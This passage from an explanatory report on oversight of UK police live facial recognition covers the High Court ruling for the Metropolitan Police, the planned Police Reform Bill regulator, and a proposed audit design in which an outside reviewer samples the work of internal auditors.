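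The second major challenge came from Shaun Thompson, the activist whom officers detained after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion. Two High Court judges rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. In a summary quoted in Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*, the court concluded that the policy "does not authorise arbitrary decision-making" and has adequate safeguards against abuse. Thompson said he would appeal, but the April judgment appears to be the latest ruling.

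The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. This suggests that the claimants did not press the point hard, so the judgment is weak evidence about whether the software treats groups equally. A ruling that a policy is lawful also does not establish that officers follow it, which is for an auditor to check.

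Thompson and Carlo had some success before they lost their case. After they started it in 2024, the force reviewed its policy, and the commissioner accepted that parts of the old policy were not clearly expressed. The September 2024 policy removed several broad watchlist categories, including victims and the associates of other people on the list, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The judges therefore upheld a narrower policy than the one in force when officers stopped Thompson. The force also paid him a settlement. Big Brother Watch still objects that the policy allows cameras in "crime hotspots", which could cover most of London, according to its expert evidence.

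A court can review only the cases that people bring, and most people whom officers stop for five minutes and release will never bring one. Thompson, who did bring a case, knew that a camera had misidentified him, found a campaign group to support him and waited almost two years for a judgment.

### What the planned UK law would add

The government intends to regulate police facial recognition through its Police Reform Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, the King's Speech in May 2026 promised a single expert body for advice and oversight. Biometric Update reports that this body would be able to pause deployments and that police would have to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race. The body would also be consulted on a new code of practice.

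A power to pause deployments would go further than anything an inspectorate or a consensual audit can do now, because the regulator could act before another wrongful stop. But the regulator would first have to learn that something was wrong, and if it has to rely on the forces' own figures, it will miss any problems they leave out. William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants to know what powers of audit and inspection the regulator will have and whether it will have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*.

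People also disagree about whether approval should come before or after the police act. In his earlier response to the government's consultation, Webster proposed that an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses in advance (Biometric Update, *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*). Twelve digital rights groups want a judge or an independent authority to approve every live deployment, much as the EU requires. Big Brother Watch, one of the twelve, says that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if police breach them.

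Private watchlists may come under the law too. Policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the bill would make the rules for private crime prevention consistent with those for police "where this is appropriate", according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the code for private users to be mandatory. Rules for private users would matter if a British organisation began sending alerts to police, as Project NOLA did. The government plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50 and has not said that it will wait for the regulator before doing so.

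### A design that uses both

Insiders recognised both the misuse of Auror and the problem with Project NOLA's alerts before any outside reviewer acted. Realistically, only they can read thousands of files a year. But New York's supervisors missed nearly all the unlawful stops they reviewed, and commanders ignored or rejected many of their own auditors' findings. It makes sense for insiders to do most of the checking and for an outsider to measure how well they do it.

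Suppose internal auditors read 400 alert records and find that 20 break the rules, a rate of 5 per cent. An outside reviewer then receives those 20 files, mixed with 100 chosen at random from the 380 that passed, without the auditors' verdicts. She agrees about the 20 and finds four more breaches among the 100:

missed breaches ≈ 380 × 4 ÷ 100 ≈ 15

About 35 of the 400 records therefore break the rules, or nearly 9 per cent, and the internal auditors found only 57 per cent of the breaches. The estimate is rough, because four in 100 is consistent with anything from about 4 to 38 missed breaches. Repeating the exercise every quarter would make the estimate more precise and show whether the internal auditors were improving. At 15 minutes a file, each review would take 30 hours, and several small forces could share a reviewer.

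The reviewer should also repeat the face comparison in some of these cases. Essex Police went further and let Cambridge researchers test its cameras. As a result, the force paused its use of the cameras before the regulator's own audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Outside reviewers need a way to hear from staff directly. If the Metropolitan Police had automatically sent the regulator its two internal reports about Auror, the regulator could have started asking questions while officers were still using the platform. Officers should also be able to report an unapproved system without going through the commander who tolerates it.

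Each finding needs a deadline and a named person who must respond. Some New York commanders rejected findings they disagreed with. A commander who disagrees with an auditor should instead have to send the file to the outside reviewer, whose decision would settle the dispute. If the force takes no action by the deadline, the case should go to a body that can order a remedy, such as a regulator with enforcement powers or a judge. The police board should receive the number of overdue cases every quarter.

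The reviewer should also publish which systems and units she examined, who chose them and what she left out. If the federal auditors in New Orleans had been required to list every system that could send an officer a match, they would have needed to ask officers which apps were on their phones.
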